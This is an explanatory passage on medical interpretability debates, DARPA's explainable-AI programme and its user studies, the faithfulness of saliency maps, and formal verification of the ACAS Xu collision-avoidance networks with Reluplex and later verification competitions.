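The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should prioritise tested accuracy over explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can interpret it, the extra errors will harm some patients. On London's view, the hospital needs evidence that something outweighs this harm.

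London reads the asthma case differently from Caruana. The model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, which for asthmatics included intensive care. The mistake would have been to use its predictions for a different task, deciding who needs care. London proposes approving a model only for a specific task, testing it at that task on varied real-world data, and comparing it with current practice in a trial before doctors rely on it.

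Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and the asthmatics among them had also gone to intensive care and survived, so a model with the asthma error would have scored well because of it. More data of the same kind would not have helped. Caruana (2017) makes this point in a talk with an imaginary model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, and insists that an expert must still be able to understand and edit the model before anyone uses it on patients.

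London's trials are a much stronger safeguard than a test set, but they can also miss the asthma error. In a cautious trial, the model would make predictions in the background while doctors treated patients as before. Asthmatics would still go to intensive care, so the model would still look right. The error would appear only once doctors began to follow the model's advice and sent the first asthmatics home. Researchers could prevent this by asking beforehand whether treatment had affected the recorded deaths. They could ask this without a readable model, but in the 1990s a readable rule drew attention to asthma.

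London's warning about readable models is also fair, because a doctor may mistake a clear curve for a cause and may not notice an error that agrees with medical opinion. The asthma rule was easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors knew. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. Some ethicists also defend post-hoc explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate ones can help clinicians.

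Interpretability and validation help catch different errors, so a hospital has good reason to want both. If a readable model is nearly as accurate as a black box, as is the case for many small tabular datasets, the hospital should use the readable model and still test it in a trial. If the black box is clearly better, the hospital can at least train a readable model on the same data and have doctors check its graphs for patterns like the asthma rule. This check is better at finding problems in the data than in the black box, which may have learned a harmful pattern that the readable model missed.

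## DARPA's programme on explainable AI

Readable models are hardest to build for images, video and other raw data, which make up much of what military analysts handle. The other option is to keep the deep network and add explanations of its outputs. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds new technology for the US military, paid twelve research teams to develop such explanations and test whether they helped people.

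### What analysts and operators lacked

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes two kinds of user. One is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software that sifts large amounts of data. The analyst has to decide which ones to pursue or report, although many are false alarms and the software may become less accurate as the data change. The other is a test operator who has to judge which missions an autonomous vehicle can handle, including missions its designers never planned for.

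DARPA wanted these users to know why a system gave one output and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct it. Only the first is about a single output. A table of error rates for different conditions would do much to show when a system fails, and producing one would not require looking inside the network.

Eleven of the teams built systems that produced explanations, and the twelfth, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

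### The chart

The programme's manager presented the plan to prospective bidders the day after the call came out. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, plotted machine learning methods by accuracy and explainability. Deep learning had the highest accuracy and the lowest explainability, while decision trees had the lowest accuracy and the highest explainability. The programme aimed to make methods more explainable while keeping their accuracy high.

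Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data. Neither axis has units. Rudin also doubts that anyone would defend the chart's implied comparison of a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep network. The chart also omits the gains from correcting the data, such as those in Rudin's New York project.

Gunning's slide labels explainability "notional", and *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) calls the whole chart a "notional graph", so DARPA did not present the chart as a measurement. But the call for proposals states as fact that the tension between accuracy and explainability is "inherent", and others have repeated this as fact. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022), a brief on military uses of explainable AI, treats low performance as the default for explainable systems. That assumption is often wrong for small tables of meaningful variables,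 like those in the hospital studies.

One of the programme's own results also fits the chart badly. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation technique to check whether a network was relying on the right parts of an image. According to programme manager Matt Turek's July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, this raised the network's accuracy in distinguishing similar aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent.

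### How the explanations work

Some teams built the explanation into the network. Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that software could turn the active neurons into a sentence like "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". The Berkeley team trained additional networks to produce explanations. Such sentences can describe the picture correctly without giving the reason for the output. The network might have recognised the bicycle by the rider's helmet, for example. The reasoning that language models write out may likewise not be the reason for their output.

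Heat maps, also called saliency maps, colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which here measures how the score S for a category changes with each pixel x, written ∂S/∂x, rather than how the cost function changes with each weight, as in training. For a model with only two pixels and S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the map is (3, −2), so brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening the second lowers it. Gradient maps of real photographs tend to look speckled, so researchers have devised variants that are easier to look at. GradCAM uses the network's last image-processing layer and produces a coarse patch of colour. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it moves back through the layers and produces crisp outlines.

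Local surrogate models treat the network as a sealed box. The best known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. It makes many altered copies of one input, runs them through the network and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The range-warning network described earlier has only one input, so a method like LIME would try ranges around 4.9 km, for example, and fit a straight line:

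```
score ≈ 0.50 − 0.4 × (r − 4.9)
```

An engineer could see from this that the warning stops at 4.9 km instead of the required 5 km, which is not apparent from the network's seven numbers. But at 8 km the line gives −0.74, an impossible score, while the network gives 0.03. The explanation holds only near the chosen input, and the line does not show how near.

Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In machine learning, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the score. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a ship is military from two features, high speed and a silent transponder, the device that broadcasts a ship's identity:

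| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Silent transponder only | 0.30 |
| High speed only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The transponder adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes after speed. The method averages over both orders:

```
transponder = ½ × [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.20)] = 0.40
speed       = ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.30)] = 0.30
```

The two values add up to 0.70, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.80. The method's main attraction is that it leaves no part of the score unexplained.

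Shapley values do not show how the features combine, though. A different model might also start at 0.10 and end at 0.80, but score 0.50 for the transponder alone and 0.40 for speed alone. Its Shapley values would be the same, 0.40 for the transponder and 0.30 for speed. If a watch officer then learns that the transponder is merely broken and discounts it, the first model's score falls to 0.20 and the second's only to 0.40. An officer who had seen only the Shapley values could not have predicted which score would result.

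The user also has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, since the model still needs a value for speed. Software often fills in the speeds of other ships, and the result depends on which ships it uses. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of features. The 46 variables in the pneumonia data would give about 70 trillion combinations, so SHAP, the most widely used version, generally approximates the values.

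### What happened when people used them

DARPA judged explanations mainly by their effect on people. Gunning and Aha list measures that include user satisfaction, how well users could predict the system's behaviour and perform the task, and whether they knew when to rely on the system. The evaluation plan compared full explanations with partial explanations, no explanations, and an ordinary system that could not produce any.

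Turek counted 12,700 participants. About 10,800 did an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. Turek concluded that users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need the help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

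The slides do not give the size of any of these effects. The users' preference is also weak evidence of a benefit. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's own ratings did not predict how well they made decisions. The 2020 study also found that results from simplified tasks did not carry over to real decision-making tasks, so the other findings should be treated with caution too.

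Two of the teams published more detail. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at Oregon State University in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the participants guessed which of four areas the AI would attack, then saw what it did. One group received no explanation, one saw heat maps, one saw bars showing the rewards the AI predicted for each choice, and one saw both.

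When participants described how the AI worked at the end of the two-hour session, only the group that had seen both heat maps and bars scored significantly better than the group with no explanation. In every group, guesses about the AI's next move varied widely from one decision to the next, and no one showed signs of improving with practice. This is discouraging for a commander who wants to know what a system will do next.

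The Oregon team got better results by changing how people used the explanations. It adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. Users write down what they think should happen, watch what happens, describe what happened and why, and then record what they have learned. Among people given the same explanations, those who followed this procedure found significantly more of the AI's reasoning flaws and raised fewer false alarms than those who did not.

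The clearest success came from a team led by Charles River Analytics. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues had people defend a base in the video game StarCraft II with two groups of soldiers, one of which they could hand over to an AI. The researchers had deliberately made the AI fail in about a third of the attacks. Under one hidden rule, it stopped shooting if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

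After studying explanations of the AI's past actions, participants got better at choosing when to use it and scored higher. They also often used their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left, so that the AI would keep shooting. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. But they had planted failures that could be described in a sentence. A real network's failures are rarely so simple, and an explanation of them may be too long or vague to act on.

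Even in this favourable setting, some users understood correct explanations but rejected them, saying they made no sense because no human would fail in that way. Others talked about the AI as if it were human, for example calling it "scared of the big enemies". Some read elaborate goals and tactics into simple behaviour, such as attacking the nearest enemy. Druce and colleagues found that dislodging these beliefs took strong examples of good and bad behaviour and a guided tutorial. An operator who has a few seconds to read a heat map is unlikely to have such examples or a tutorial.

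Sometimes an AI system has no reason for its actions that a person could use. Druce and colleagues first tried to explain an AI that played Amidar, a 1980s arcade game, about as well as a person. It seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but their method could not produce a sensible explanation of why. When they removed enemies, moved the player or marked part of the board as already visited, its score fell sharply. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions, and the researchers compared it to an actor following a script. Trying to explain the system was still useful because it revealed a weakness that could not be seen in its ordinary scores.

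### Testing whether a heat map depends on the model

A user study can't show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model produced its output, because people may find a false explanation clear and satisfying. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrawing the heat map each time. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

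| Heat map method | Result after randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | The map changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The numbers change, but people can still make out the bird |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | The map barely changes |

The methods in the middle row adjust the plain gradient. One multiplies it by the brightness of each pixel, and the other adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Both carry some of the original picture into the map, so a viewer may think the network is responding to the bird when it no longer can.

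In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. Networks memorised the wrong labels with more than 95 per cent accuracy but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to scans at random cannot explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

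The maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard program that traces outlines and involves no training. Outlines usually coincide with the object in the picture, so a map that traces them looks right whatever the network is doing.

Later work disputes how widely these results apply. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. When researchers put several objects in one picture and trained networks to respond to only one of them, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the original tests to networks that locate objects in a scene, a common task for drones, and found that explanations of one such network, EfficientDet-D0, passed. A method's results on one task therefore don't establish whether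 it will work on another. Buyers can check this with little effort by running the test on their own network and images.

Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats the test as a minimum that even the most naive method should meet. Rudin gives an example of what can still go wrong, in which heat maps for one photograph of a dog looked essentially the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps showed which part of the image mattered but not how the network used it. Demonstrations usually show only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

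Surrogate models can also mislead by reproducing a model's outputs from features the model doesn't use. Rudin describes a system that predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate could reproduce its predictions fairly well with a rule about race, although the system never uses race. A defendant given that rule as an explanation would be misled about how the system worked.

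A more direct check is to change the feature that the explanation picks out and see whether the output changes. For example, an investigator might black out the grain lorry's tarpaulin in the image. However, the score may fall only because the blacked-out patch is unlike anything in the training data. Covering other patches of the same size gives a fair comparison.

### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

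Turek's finding that explanations are more useful when the AI is wrong is encouraging, because those are the cases where a human check matters. Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their final decisions more accurate.

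The two results may be compatible. In the StarCraft study, people spent time learning where the AI failed, then used that knowledge to decide when to rely on it. Someone who reads an explanation alongside a single piece of advice often has no independent way to check it, so the explanation may mainly make the advice more persuasive.

Making people think first seems to reduce their overreliance on AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* describes a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues compared simple explanations with three designs that forced users to engage with the problem, one of which split the decision into two steps. These designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but participants liked them less. A buyer who chose an interface by user satisfaction would therefore have picked one that was worse at reducing overreliance.

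Tests with specialists have also been disappointing. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes two projects by one research group, on detecting fraud in online shopping and on matching scientific papers to reviewers. In both, popular explanation methods did not improve people's performance, even though tasks like these had motivated the methods.

In the wider literature, some studies find that explanations improve task performance, while others find negligible or even negative effects, as Haag notes in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI*, published in December 2025, still describes the evidence as inconclusive for explanations that show how much each feature contributed, such as Shapley values.

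Recent work for military users has done more to propose and study interfaces than to show that explanations improve soldiers' decisions. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German defence company and a research institute, describes a hypothetical case in which an officer aboard a submarine uses software that cannot classify a boat on the surface as military or civilian. Heat maps show that the score for "military" comes largely from a harpoon, and the officer realises that the vessel is a fishing boat.

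This example shows well how an explanation could help, because the officer has knowledge of harpoons that the network lacks. But no one tested the idea on real officers, and it assumes that the map shows what the network relied on. A map that only traced outlines might highlight the harpoon regardless, and the officer would then dismiss the warning for no good reason, which could be fatal if the boat were a disguised warship.

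Medical triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, is a similar case. Woods, of the company SoarTech, worked on a pilot study in which 263 civilians made simulated triage decisions with an AI's advice. Some saw explanations by default, some had to press a button to see them, and some had none. The researchers chose people without medical training to study how trust forms, but an army could not assume that its medics would react the same way, because medics have knowledge to check an explanation against.

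### What an explanation requirement can ask for

Researchers increasingly recommend testing explanations on the task and the people they are meant for. Dagstuhl's *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, includes a talk by Simone Stumpf on why so many studies measure explainable AI wrongly. Stumpf returns to the original 2016 aims, none of which a satisfaction survey measures: to explain a decision and the reasoning behind it, to increase the user's understanding, and to give people without AI expertise an appropriate degree of trust.

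If a contract says only that outputs must be "explainable", any supplier can satisfy it by attaching a heat map, so the requirement is hard to enforce. A contract can reasonably require evidence on two points.

To show that explanations are faithful to the model, the supplier can randomise the network's weights and check that the explanations change, using images from the intended mission. It can then alter the features that the explanations pick out and report how often the output changes as expected. If the explanations come from a surrogate model, the supplier should also report how closely the surrogate agrees with the network around the cases it explains. The supplier can do all this without revealing its weights to the buyer, although an independent tester would want to repeat the checks.

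The other is a measured improvement in people's decisions. The trial should use the intended operators under realistic time pressure, with and without explanations, and include plenty of cases in which the AI is wrong. A single accuracy figure is not enough. Suppose that operators make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the AI's advice is right in 900 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
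|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 900 | 850 | 880 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Correct final decisions, of 1,000 | 890 | 900 |

With these invented figures, a supplier could truthfully advertise an improvement from 89 to 90 per cent. But the operators now catch only 20 of the AI's errors, down from 40, and do no better than the AI alone. This might be acceptable for sorting photographs, but if the wrong advice is to strike a civilian lorry, the explanations have made the system more dangerous. The contract should therefore set separate limits on how often operators accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, depending on how much harm each would do.

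An explanation can change whether a person approves a strike, so it needs testing as much as the network does, even though such a trial is expensive and a supplier could object that it holds explanations to a higher standard than other parts of the interface. If the explanation fails, the buyer can leave it out and use the operator's few seconds to show something simpler, such as the error rate for similar targets in similar conditions.

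## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove how a neural network will behave without being able to explain why. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined set. Much of the research on verifying neural networks has used ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a very large lookup table with small neural networks. The tradeoff is unusually easy to see because the networks are harder to check than the table and almost their only advantage is that they use less memory.

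### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how its designers produced the advice with dynamic programming, an optimisation method that works backwards from possible outcomes to find the best action in each situation. The method balanced the risk of collision against the disruption of needless alerts. It produced a table with a score for every possible piece of advice in millions of situations, each described by seven inputs:

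| Symbol | Input |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| v_own | The aircraft's own speed |
| v_int | The intruder's speed |
| τ | Time until the two are no longer safely separated in height |
| a_prev | The previous advice |

There are five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no turn. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

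The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers cut it by a factor of 180 by dropping entries in areas where the scores changed smoothly, but the 120 million situations that remained still needed more than 2 gigabytes. Modern hardware can easily store that much, but certifying new computers for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted a version that would run on older ones. They judged that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

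The developers considered decision trees, but trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6 per cent of situations. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters needed only 2.4 megabytes and differed in 2 per cent. However, it took 50 times as long as the table to produce advice, so the developers trained 45 small networks instead, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Together these take up less than 3 megabytes, and they run slightly faster than the table.

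The two best advisories often had nearly equal scores, so small errors in a network's scores could put them in the wrong order. With the usual squared-error cost function, a network matched the table's turning advice only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. When the developers added a heavier penalty for errors that could change the order, this rose to between 90 and 94 per cent.

Julian and colleagues then compared the table with the 45 networks in 10 million simulated encounters:

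| Version | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Probability of reversing a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 147 | 2.7% |
| First 45 networks | 185 | 4.8% |
| Final 45 networks | 145 | 3.1% |

The first networks were clearly worse than the table, partly because the table included a penalty that started and stopped abruptly, which small networks reproduce badly. The developers removed this penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to add it back afterwards. The final networks were about as safe as the table, and the difference between 145 and 147 is too small to count as an improvement.

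The table is still easier to check than the network. When an input falls between two listed situations, the system uses the nearest one, so the table has a finite number of answers and a program can check them all. The network computes a new answer for every combination of distance, angle and speed, so it could give bad advice between the listed situations even if it agreed with the table in all 120 million of them. Certifying a computer with enough memory to hold the table might take less work than ruling out such errors.

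### Why 300 units make 2^300 cases

The ACAS Xu networks do not use the sigmoid function described earlier. Their neurons are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which apply a simpler function:

```
ReLU(x) = max(0, x)
```

If the weighted total x is positive, the unit is active and outputs x. If x is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs 0.

If the active units were known in advance, the network would only multiply by constants and add. Linear programming, a standard technique, could then quickly determine whether any input makes the network break a given rule. But which units are active depends on the input, so a checker has to consider both states of each unit, which gives 2^n cases for n units. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which makes about 2 × 10^90 cases, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

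*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. The paper also presented a program, Reluplex, that is fast enough for some real networks.

### A proof by hand

A network with two units is small enough to check on paper. This invented example takes the distance to an intruder, x, in kilometres:

```
h1 = max(0, 3 − x)
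h2 = max(0, x − 1)
y  = h1 − 0.5·h2        warn if y > 0
```

The requirement is that it must warn at every distance up to 2 km. In symbols, if 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, then y > 0. To prove this, a verifier searches for a violation, meaning an x between 0 and 2 for which y ≤ 0. The two units give four cases:

| h1 | h2 | Values of x in this case | y | Violation requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 1 to 2 | 3.5 − 1.5x | x of at least 2.33 |
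| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | 3 − x | x of at least 3 |
| Inactive | Active | None, as h1 is inactive only from 3 km | – | – |
| Inactive | Inactive | None, for the same reason | – | – |

None of the cases allows a violation, so the requirement holds for every distance between 0 and 2 km, including those nobody has tested. If the customer extends the requirement to 2.5 km, the first case allows a violation. At 2.4 km, h1 is 0.6, h2 is 1.4 and y is −0.1, so the network does not warn. Engineers can run the network on this counterexample to confirm the fault.

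The last two rows were unnecessary because h1 is always active. Since x is at most 2, the total 3 − x is at least 1. Reluplex relies heavily on this shortcut. It repeatedly narrows the range of values each unit can receive, and when the range lies entirely above or below zero, it does not need to split that unit.

Reluplex also puts off splitting for as long as it can. It starts with values that break some of the rules and repairs them one at a time. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with another two-unit network:

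```
h1 = max(0, x)     h2 = max(0, −x)     y = h1 + h2
```

Reluplex has to determine whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every value at 0. Since y is too low, it raises y to 0.5 and raises h1 to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. Now h1 does not match max(0, x), because x is still 0, so Reluplex raises x to 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. Every rule now holds, so Reluplex has found an answer, x = 0.5, without splitting either unit.

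On the real networks, Reluplex split a unit only after five failed repairs. After it had split about 10 per cent of the units, narrowing the ranges often settled all the others.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for ACAS Xu. In the version of the networks they tested, the advisory with the lowest score wins. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

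```
If   1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800            (feet)
     −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06             (radians: almost straight ahead)
     ψ ≥ 3.10                     (radians: almost the opposite heading)
     v_own ≥ 980,  v_int ≥ 960    (feet per second)
then the score of "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five
```

These are the results for all ten, with each property applied to between one and 45 networks:

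| | Property, in brief | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score of "clear" stays below a limit | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 proved | 8 |
| 4 | Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: not "clear" | 42 proved | 3 |
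| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Proved | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear" | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large difference in height: no strong turn | Ran out of time | – |
| 8 | Large difference in height, after weak left: "clear" or weak left | Violated | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, after weak right: strong left | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear" | Proved | 6 |

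In total, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing, and ran out of time on five questions. On a set of eight simpler questions, the best general-purpose solver answered three with a limit of four hours per question, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault, because the network's output differed from the lookup table's for that input. Simulations had also shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 violations of property 2 exposed a fault in the property instead. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after an earlier turn they may rank "clear" last even when the intruder is far away, which the researchers judged acceptable. Writing correct properties takes as much expertise as writing any other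 requirement.

Reluplex can also test for adversarial examples. Katz and colleagues chose five inputs and asked whether any change of up to a given size could alter the advice. For one input, a change of 0.05 in the network's scaled inputs could alter it, but no change of up to 0.025 could. For another, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 would alter the advice, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. Larger changes take longer to check because more of the network's units can switch state.

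Training a neural network breaks the traceability from requirements to software, and these proofs restore part of it. Nobody can identify the weights that implement property 3, but an engineer can link the requirement to a proof about the whole network. Retraining changes the weights, so the team has to repeat every proof for each new version.

### From one answer to a whole flight

A proof establishes only the property being checked. In property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. A turn of 3 degrees per second would hardly help by then. Proving this property rules out an absurd answer but does not show that the network gives useful advice in time.

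Answering that question requires closed-loop analysis, which follows both aircraft through a whole encounter, with new advice every second. Open-loop analysis checks one answer from one network. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the closed loop under very favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed advice at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

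Bak and Tran started from every possible near mid-air collision, which they defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, and worked backwards second by second. Positions, speeds and angles can take infinitely many values, so Bak and Tran rounded them to a grid. At each step, they ran the networks on the possible earlier positions to find those where the advice would have led to the collision. If they got back to a point where the two aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system has not yet started to act, they had found an encounter that the system failed to prevent. They then replayed that encounter without the rounding.

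Bak and Tran had hoped to prove the system safe, but their search usually found a real failure within a minute. In one failure, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but could not get out of the way. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle jumps from −π to π. These two values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause, which gives engineers something specific to investigate, as a collision rate alone would not.

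Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million random encounters when the aircraft were at the same height, but only 0.07 per batch when the height difference was changing. The backward search also found failures at speeds where 150 million simulations produced none.

Bak and Tran proved safety for a restricted case, in which the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the system rounds its inputs before using them. The proof took 32 minutes. Few unmanned aircraft approach these speeds, which are close to the speed of sound, and safety failed at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

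These results apply to an early prototype. Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the original table, so it isn't clear how many of the failures came from the compression. A system can also reduce collisions overall while causing a few new ones. But the aircraft could still collide even though all 84 proofs of properties 3 and 4 were correct.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the first sum is rounded to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) identifies precision and the order of operations as the two main sources of such discrepancies in networks.

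A verifier may therefore prove a property of a network's mathematical definition, while the computer on the aircraft runs a slightly different calculation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit this difference. They developed an efficient search for inputs that broke a verifier's robustness guarantee, and designed networks that caused another verifier to give wrong results.

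Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in a proof but do not guarantee that it is correct.

This problem still occurs in practice. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. The organisers published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for rounding and one that allowed an error of one millionth, and two of the seven tools swapped places in the rankings between the two sets.

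If developers know the maximum rounding error, they can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stronger property than they need, such as y > 0.001 instead of y > 0. Some verifiers allow for rounding error at every step. Bak and Tran's approach mostly avoids the problem because it runs the network instead of reasoning about its formulas, but it gets the full benefit only if the network runs on the same type of computer as the aircraft carries.

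### How far the tools reach in 2025 and 2026

Verification has become much faster since Reluplex. In the 2025 competition, each tool had 116 seconds to answer each of 186 questions about ACAS Xu, based on the same ten properties. Three tools answered all of them, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. They also resolved property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time. After retraining, a team could therefore repeat the whole set within six hours.

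The overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, had these results on four of the benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Free inputs | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 each | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |

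The photograph result slightly understates what the tool can do, because its developers proposed that benchmark and left out the cases that a basic version of their method could already prove. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Three tools answered every question about a set of image-generating networks that had up to 68 million parameters but only five free inputs. Newer designs are harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly.

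Some methods scale to larger networks by giving only probabilistic guarantees. The tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 photograph questions, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so their results must conflict on at least 19. NNV's entry included a probabilistic method, which may explain the conflict. When the organisers allowed for rounding, they counted 19 of NNV's answers in the main contest as wrong. A buyer who receives a "verified" network should therefore ask which method the supplier used, and preferably have a second tool check the result.

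*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest, which, like its predecessors, compared tools on scalability and speed and concentrated on open-loop properties. Closed-loop safety matters more to a pilot, but fewer tools can analyse it. Sasaki (2026) reports on a separate contest for closed-loop behaviour, in which four tools took part.

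### Nobody can define a runway

All ten ACAS Xu properties rely on interpretable inputs. An engineer can write "1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800" because ρ is a distance. The network contributed by the aerospace company Collins, which estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts, also has interpretable inputs. One of its properties describes how the estimate should change when sensor readings shift steadily in one direction.

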